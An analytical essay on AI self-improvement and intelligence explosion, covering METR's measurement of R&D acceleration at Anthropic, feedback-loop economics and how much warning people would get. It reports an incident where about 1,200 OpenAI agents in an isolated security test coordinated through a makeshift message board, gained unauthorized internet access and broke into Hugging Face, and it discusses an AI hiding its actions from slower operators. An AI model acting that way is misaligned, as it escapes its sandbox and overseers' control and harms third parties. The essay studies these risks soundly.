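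The group found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than 100 years ahead. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a ceramic that became superconducting at an unusually high temperature in 1987. Large breaks do happen, but this count overstates how common they are because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them.

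Some of the ten cases have little relevance to AI. A government or company can break the record for the largest ship or the longest bridge by paying for one, so such a record is weak evidence of a new understanding of engineering. Nuclear weapons are a closer match to Yudkowsky's argument, since they used a new source of energy and a chain reaction with a threshold.

Even for nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depends on the measure. They brought a huge leap in explosive energy per kilogram. AI Impacts found no clear leap in energy per dollar, though its evidence on costs was weak. A new kind of AI could likewise jump ahead in ability but cost so much to run that its early effects were modest.

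### Smooth progress up to 2026

The best record of general progress in AI is an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the pace increased by about 90% around April 2024, to some 15 points a year. It has stayed close to that since, so progress became faster without a sudden jump in the scores.

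The record fits Christiano's expectations better than it fits sudden breakthroughs. In 2021 he also predicted, roughly correctly, that a series of coding assistants, each slightly less bad than the last, would greatly speed up programming well before AI became overwhelming.

However, an index can hide jumps. If one ability out of 20 suddenly improves sharply, the average moves only a little, but that ability could be the one that matters for self-improvement. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had brought. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He noted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but that AI companies are investing far more in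 automating it.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

By then, Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual rise, was warning that very rapid progress might be close. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

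*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes his reasons at greater length. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. He had changed his mind further in the previous two months because AI now did so well on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, was consistent with the pace of AI progress at Anthropic having roughly doubled over the past six to twelve months.

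His date had changed much more than his picture of how the rise would happen. In the 2021 exchange he had suggested that once AI doubled the pace of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to one year, so if this rough sketch is right and AI has now doubled the pace, all the later doublings would fit into the next twelve months, with no break in the curve. But the sketch leaves out any minimum length for a round of improvement, and the pace may have doubled partly for other reasons.

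Christiano didn't claim to have calculated his odds. In the first of his three lectures that month (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he said that no quantitative model existed for the chance of an AI takeover, and that any number was someone's subjective opinion. Other specialists gave different odds for a rapid rise. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who led the study of Stockfish, gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, put the chance above 50%.

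Christiano's 2018 test could count as a win for Yudkowsky even if every measure of AI's ability had followed a smooth curve. This could happen in Christiano's own fastest scenario. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output began to double every year soon afterwards, no four-year doubling could finish before the first one-year doubling, because output has not been growing nearly fast enough to double in the four years to 2028.

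## How strong the feedback loop is in AI companies today

Christiano's warning rested partly on METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. News about AI companies often mixes up three claims: that AI does much of the research work, that AI makes progress faster, and that the faster progress sustains itself. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

A company that is short of computing power for experiments could hand most of its research to AI and still progress at its old pace. Even if AI doubled that pace, progress might slow again unless the company kept buying more computers every year.

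### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on the strength of this feedback loop in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, another Anthropic post introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published the same month, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

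| Company's figure | What it counts | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Amount of code | Direct the work and review it |
| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Work in which Claude takes the lead, as rated by Anthropic's own models | Supervise |
| OpenAI has an "automated research intern" | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Set the priorities and direct the work |
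| OpenAI's models completed 86% of the shortest research tasks without help | Tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes | Step in on the rest |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding models grew 100-fold in six months | Computing power used, whatever it achieved | Not stated |

These figures measure different things, so we cannot combine them into one percentage. Anthropic warned that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a July announcement, must have started from a share of 1% or less, because no share can exceed 100%.

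Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks on Anthropic's chart but completed none entirely on its own. He also compares OpenAI's figures with standard tests. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate without help only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could reach the same rate on three-hour programming tasks. From the trend in test scores, Naam would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reach it on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as OpenAI reported.

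Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. He also notes that OpenAI's result for July was similar to the average for the whole period, which suggests little progress. But researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which could keep the success rate flat even as the models improve. OpenAI's data show that its models still needed a lot of help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

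Good research also takes more than writing the code for a study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But the experiment shows how an AI could do nearly all the visible work on a project and the project could still fail for lack of judgement.

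### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

The easiest way to find out whether AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. METR tested how reliable such answers are in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

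Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI than they would have without it.

The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because the tools have improved enormously since early 2025. Even for the tools of that time, its results varied widely. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later re-analysis, put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, and concluded that the data were compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns. But the trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them.

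Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains, with a survey in the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview putting their productivity at about four times its normal level. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked how the survey question was worded and how long people spent answering it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the number of people surveyed, the survey's framing and its coarse questions.

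According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model in late 2026 said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

If those 12-fold gains were accurate and nothing else held research back, Anthropic's progress would be about 12 times as fast as without AI. METR's measurement, described below, is closer to two. If staff overestimated their gains by as much as participants in the 2025 trial did, the true gain would still be about eight-fold. Scarce computing power could explain much of the remaining gap. Under the formula given earlier for combining labour with computing power, 12 times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if *ρ* is 0, 2.6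 times if it is −0.4 and 1.8 times if it is −1. So the staff might be nearly right about their own work even if the company as a whole progresses only twice as fast.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid surveys by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code. He concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. In one common economic model, eight times as much code doubles output (the cube root of eight is two) if coding contributes a third of the value of research and everything else stays the same. If coding contributes half, output rises 2.8-fold.

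Kwa's conclusion depends on each new line of code being as useful and concise as before 2025. But AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may merge code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. Others at METR disagree with his result. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, which also depends on other inputs.

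### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the results of Anthropic's research to determine whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

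The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index described earlier. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR had reasons to expect a smaller change. Research usually has diminishing returns, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, but most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

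The confidence interval covers only part of this uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

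The top score on Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, so there is no comparable change in the public record of AI progress. One reason for the difference is that METR could include unreleased Anthropic models, three of which finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says that, based on released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

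### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR studied Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the company's faster progress. Anthropic continued to use more computing power, but steady growth would explain only progress at the old pace.

The remaining possible causes include more staff, better training data, a few lucky discoveries and AI. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

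If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. But the range is wide. If the pace is really only 1.3 times what it was and AI is responsible for half of the increase, AI has made progress just 15% faster.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training. Some researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

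METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded from this that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in the result. The conclusion also goes further than the finding, because a company with enough computing power to continue at its present pace may still have too little to go much faster.

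METR listed reasons why it might be wrong in either direction:

- **The acceleration could be greater than METR thinks.** Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, AI may take over more of the research, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.
- **The acceleration could be smaller.** Causes other than AI may have mattered more, Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, and AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

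The factor of two may not apply to all tasks, since progress may be faster on those that are easily checked. A model could improve twice as fast at fixing faulty programs without improving twice as fast at choosing which research project to pursue.

### What the public cannot check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

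Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled part of the investigation. Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR thought openly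 criticising redactions could put its future access to companies at risk.

### Has Anthropic reached a factor of two?

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling, and Mowshowitz says the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

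METR's report suggests a smaller change since then than the headlines do. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report, which METR read, gave a central estimate of acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the same document that one important indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

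After METR's assessment, we can't rule out that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in pace. We also can't say that AI alone has doubled it, since METR guesses that AI has contributed a factor of about 1.8. It is even harder to judge whether the acceleration is sustained, because the measurement covers a single year and causes other than AI probably produced much of the acceleration at the start of it. If progress continues at the faster pace through 2027 without another boost from such causes, the case that AI is responsible will be much stronger.

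### A condition for acceleration that sustains itself

METR's result doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself, because the pace of progress could double and then stay constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. AI doesn't have to do all the research for this to happen, and even if it did, progress might not keep accelerating, because ideas could become harder to find faster than AI improves.

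They follow an improvement around the loop. More efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research makes software more efficient. At each step, they ask how large a percentage change in one quantity causes in the next, which economists call an elasticity. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three is above one:

return on research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

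The return on research is the ratio *λ*/*β* from the earlier discussion of runaway growth. Cunningham and colleagues set it to one because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with Epoch's index and estimate that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time software efficiency doubles.

With these values, each additional point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point had raised productivity by only about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback multiplier is therefore about 9/15, or 0.6.

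A doubling of software efficiency would then raise the index by 4.5 points and research effort by about half. That extra effort would eventually raise efficiency by half, which is about 0.6 of a doubling. The following rounds would bring 0.36 of a doubling, then 0.22 and so on. The gains would eventually run out, after a total of about 2.5 doublings, including the original one.

Even a loop this weak could greatly speed up progress. Suppose outside inputs, such as new computers and staff, supply one doubling of efficiency a year. Each doubling eventually leads to another one and a half, so progress settles at 2.5 times the pace it would have without the loop. In general, a loop with a multiplier *m* below one eventually makes progress 1/(1 − *m*) times as fast. A multiplier of about 0.44 would be enough for the 1.8-fold speed-up that METR's guesses imply. Anthropic could therefore have doubled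 its pace with a loop that would die out if the company stopped buying computers and hiring people.

The same doubling could also come from the early stage of a loop with a multiplier above one. AI's role in research is still growing, so the pace of progress has not had time to settle. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether each new model adds more to research than the last one did.

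### How fragile the estimate is

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. The 9% comes from what engineers say about their own productivity, and METR's trial showed how wrong such reports can be. If engineers overstate the benefit, the loop is weaker than 0.6. But the paper finds that the effect of each additional point has been growing lately, so it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

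The 15% threshold is also uncertain, and plausible values for a single input can reverse the conclusion. One estimate in the paper has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If growth in research effort is unchanged, the return on research would rise from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% per point would already be enough. But if AI agents have recently made research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

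The paper also suggests estimating the effect of capability from company spending. Older studies imply that one more point on the index lets a given amount of computing power do about 15–30% more AI research work. The effect on total research effort depends on how much AI work contributes to it, which a company's spending on each input roughly indicates. If a company spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more point would raise its total research effort by only 1.5–3%. To reach the 15% threshold, it would have to spend at least half of its research budget this way, but nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

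In September 2026 Naam was more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues, calculating that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expected AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but still with diminishing returns, and he doubted that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

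If Naam measures the loop's strength in the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, his result corresponds to a multiplier of 0.1 to 0.2, which in the long run would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without the loop. METR's later estimate of AI's contribution is well above that, so Naam's estimate is harder to defend now than it was in September. He could still be right if the current acceleration is temporary, or if AI's share of it is much smaller than METR thinks.

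### Short spurts and loops through money

A multiplier above one might later fall below one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could cause what they call growth spurts. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that part 100 times as efficient would make training as a whole only about twice as efficient, because the other part would still use as much computing power as before.

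Some parts also have limited room to improve. If the code that runs on a company's chips already runs at half the maximum possible speed, it can only get twice as fast. A company's progress might accelerate rapidly for a year as AI finds the gains that are easiest to check, then slow down when those run out. METR's measurement covers only one year and mainly uses easily checked tasks, so it could reflect a temporary acceleration of this kind.

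There is also a financial feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computers and data, which make AI more capable again. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to wait for new chips and data centres. But the two loops combined could sustain an acceleration that neither would sustain alone, so estimates of the total feedback that include only the software loop may be too low.

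Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the figures they think would help most to settle the question: how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic but could not publish much of it. In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would release its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

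## Whether there would be warning

According to METR, Anthropic's models began to improve faster in October 2025, but outsiders had no independent estimate of the change until November 2026. Whether a year's delay matters depends on the warning time, which is the period between the first recognisable sign and the last useful moment to act.

A self-improving AI could arrive without useful warning, even after years of public debate about it, if preparing for it takes longer than the time left. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam on Monday, and the dam bursts on Friday. If evacuating the valley takes a day, people have to start by Thursday, so the warning time is three days. If it takes a week, there is no warning time, even though anyone could have seen the crack.

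### Growth that outruns the response

With *k* = 0.7 a year, the power-law equation for self-improvement gives these times for each tenfold gain in capability:

| Rise in capability | Accelerating growth (*r* = 1.5) | Steady exponential growth (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 23 months | 39 months |
| 10 to 100 | 7 months | 39 months |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.3 months | 39 months |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 weeks | 39 months |

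Suppose people first recognise the danger when capability reaches 10, and nobody can stop the AI once it reaches 1,000. With accelerating growth, they have just under ten months between those points. If their response takes six months to work, that leaves less than four months of warning, compared with about six years under steady growth.

If the response takes a year, it is already too late to start. People would have had to begin when capability was about 7, less than 1% of the dangerous level. Under steady growth, they could have waited until it was about 500, half the dangerous level. So with accelerating growth, people have to act while the AI still looks far too weak to be dangerous.

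An *r* of 1.5 is on the high side. The values Chan and colleagues used for their 17-month calculation imply an *r* of about 1.4. Those for Stockfish imply about 0.92, and at that value each tenfold gain would take longer than the last. Also, if a round of improvement takes three months, a tenfold gain in three weeks can happen only as part of a bigger jump, when a new model arrives.

The time a response takes varies just as much. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up defence as well as attack in computer security. In biology, it might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. The same increase in AI capability could therefore leave enough time to repair software but too little to protect people from a disease.

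Yudkowsky gave a more extreme example in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, so he thought physics would allow a mind like ours to run a million times faster. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in under nine hours.

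But it would also experience delays as a million times longer, so a three-month training run would feel like 250,000 years. By Amdahl's law, if researchers now spend half their time waiting for experiments, thinking a million times faster would only double their pace. The example is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI could improve itself.

In an emergency, an AI that is trying to break into a computer or hide what it has done may not have to wait for any slow experiment. If its operators took one minute to notice a problem, a mind running a million times faster than a human's would have had the equivalent of almost two years to plan its next step. No current AI thinks anywhere near that fast, but even a much smaller advantage could leave people unable to respond in time.

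### Signs that are easy to misread

Yudkowsky argued in the same 2008 work that people would misjudge how close AI was to overtaking them. We tend to put a dull person near the bottom of the scale of intelligence and Einstein at the top. Yudkowsky thought the two would be almost at the same point on a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and every mind someone might build. An AI could rise steadily past the mouse and the chimpanzee while people still dismissed it as stupid because it couldn't hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. It might then cross the small gap between the dullest human and the cleverest in about a month.

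The argument has some biological support, since all human brains share nearly the same design. But the size of the gap depends on what we measure, and in some fields AI has taken a long time to cross it. In 1967 a chess program called Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 30 years later, so anyone who followed computer chess had decades of warning.

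Language models haven't followed Yudkowsky's picture either. They could write fluently years before they could do much research, so people stopped dismissing them well before they could replace a scientist. Their abilities are also too uneven to place at a single point on a scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, reports that the company's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

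Such unevenness can also mislead people by hiding steady progress. Suppose a research project has ten steps, and an AI must get every one right without help. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes about 11% of projects. At 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% about 90%. Someone who looked only at finished projects might think the AI was nearly useless until shortly before it became very good, although it had been improving at every step all along.

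Such a success rate can rise quickly. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. People who still judged the agents in October by what they could do in March would have greatly underestimated them.

Tests of AI ability are also becoming less useful, because once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show whether the next model is better. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this had happened by February 2026 to most of Anthropic's tests of how well AI works on its own. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

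METR has had the same problem with its best-known measurement, which rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

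Both kinds of task are hard to use. Timing several people on a task that takes weeks is expensive, so METR had to estimate the length of some of the new tasks. Open-ended work needs experts to judge it. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

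These results are reassuring about the present, since an AI that cannot design a useful test probably cannot direct a research programme, but they are less reassuring about how much warning there would be before that changed. If AI mainly lacks judgement, the best warning sign would be an improvement in judgement, which is one of the hardest things to measure. A score of zero also does not show how close the models came to succeeding.

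### Signs that people see but do not act on

People may recognise a sign and still do nothing. Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with at least the range of abilities that people have.) He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat filling in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent:

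| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of the time |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of the time |
| Three students | In 3 of 8 groups |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, someone would have reported it about 98% of the time. Yudkowsky explained the groups' lower rate by saying that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and sees only others who appear calm.

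He argued that a fire alarm mainly lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but no equivalent of the alarm. People could dispute what each new achievement meant, and no event would make it socially safe for everyone to act at once.

Yudkowsky added that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and three years later his reactor produced one. People further from the work had even less warning, and most of the world first heard of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

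These anecdotes show that such mistakes are possible, but not how common they are. We remember Wright's remark because he was wrong. Many inventors must have said that something was 50 years away and been right, and others have been far too optimistic, as Good was about ultraintelligent machines. Fermi's 10% was high enough to justify precautions, and it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because things with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

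Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms don't work the way he described. People often ignore an alarm, or look around to see whether anyone else is leaving. People also leave burning buildings without one, for instance because the evidence becomes stronger, they talk to each other, or someone takes the lead. If she is right, people may act even without a single decisive event, and helping them discuss the evidence openly would be more useful than waiting for an alarm.

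The experiment doesn't rule out her view. Latané and Darley interviewed the students afterwards, and those who hadn't reported the smoke generally said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some took it for steam or fumes from the air conditioning. They may have been hiding their embarrassment, but they may also have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no danger. Better evidence would help people who made an honest mistake, but people afraid of looking foolish need to know that others are worried too.

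By 2026 it had become much easier to express alarm about AI in public. In June, Anthropic warned that its own course could eventually leave people unable to control AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The company argued that the world should keep the option to slow down or pause. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected it.

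In its 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned that self-improvement could produce a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to anticipate. By November 2026, it wanted the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement.

Fear of embarrassment therefore cannot be the main obstacle any more, at least among the leaders of the largest AI companies, which supports Grace's view on this point. But the companies that issued these warnings continued to build more capable models. Each might prefer everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone, because its competitors could overtake it. A company that stops first risks losing its customers and investors, which an alarm would not change, whereas the first student to leave the smoke-filled room risked only looking silly.

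People have acted on some warning signs. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test in isolation from one another communicated through a makeshift message board. They gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the staff time it spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that it grew significantly faster after this incident. This suggests a visible accident can prompt people to act more than a forecast does, but only if it leaves them time to respond.

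### What outsiders cannot see

Governments and the public can act only on signs they can see, and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in a risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Three of its unreleased models finished training between July and October, so even a careful reader of the reports could be more than one model behind.

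If a company delays releasing its models, faster AI progress widens the gap between its internal and public models, even if its policy on secrecy stays the same. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it. If a company holds back its best model for six months and capability doubles every four months, its latest internal model will be about 2.8 times as capable as the one the public sees. If capability doubles every month, it will be 64 times as capable.

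Many researchers expect companies to keep more of their systems to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The abstract gives a higher figure, stating that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve more and more of these systems for their own use.

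The reason they gave most often was that a public release would also speed up competitors' research. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a company cannot use the same chips to serve customers and do research at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. However, ten thought companies would have to release their models to earn money and satisfy investors. The founder of a start-up said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that holding a model back is expensive.

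Field and colleagues also found that 20 of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This may overstate concern in the field. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and those worried about the subject were probably more willing to discuss it. Ten joined through personal contacts or recommendations. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, who see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

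Even a company's own warning system may not give a clear signal. Anthropic has a threshold for automating AI research. Rodriguez explains it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

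METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the company appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of METR's separate assessment and Anthropic's policy.

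METR's two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. In the example with accelerating growth, the whole rise from 100 to 1,000 takes less than 16 weeks.

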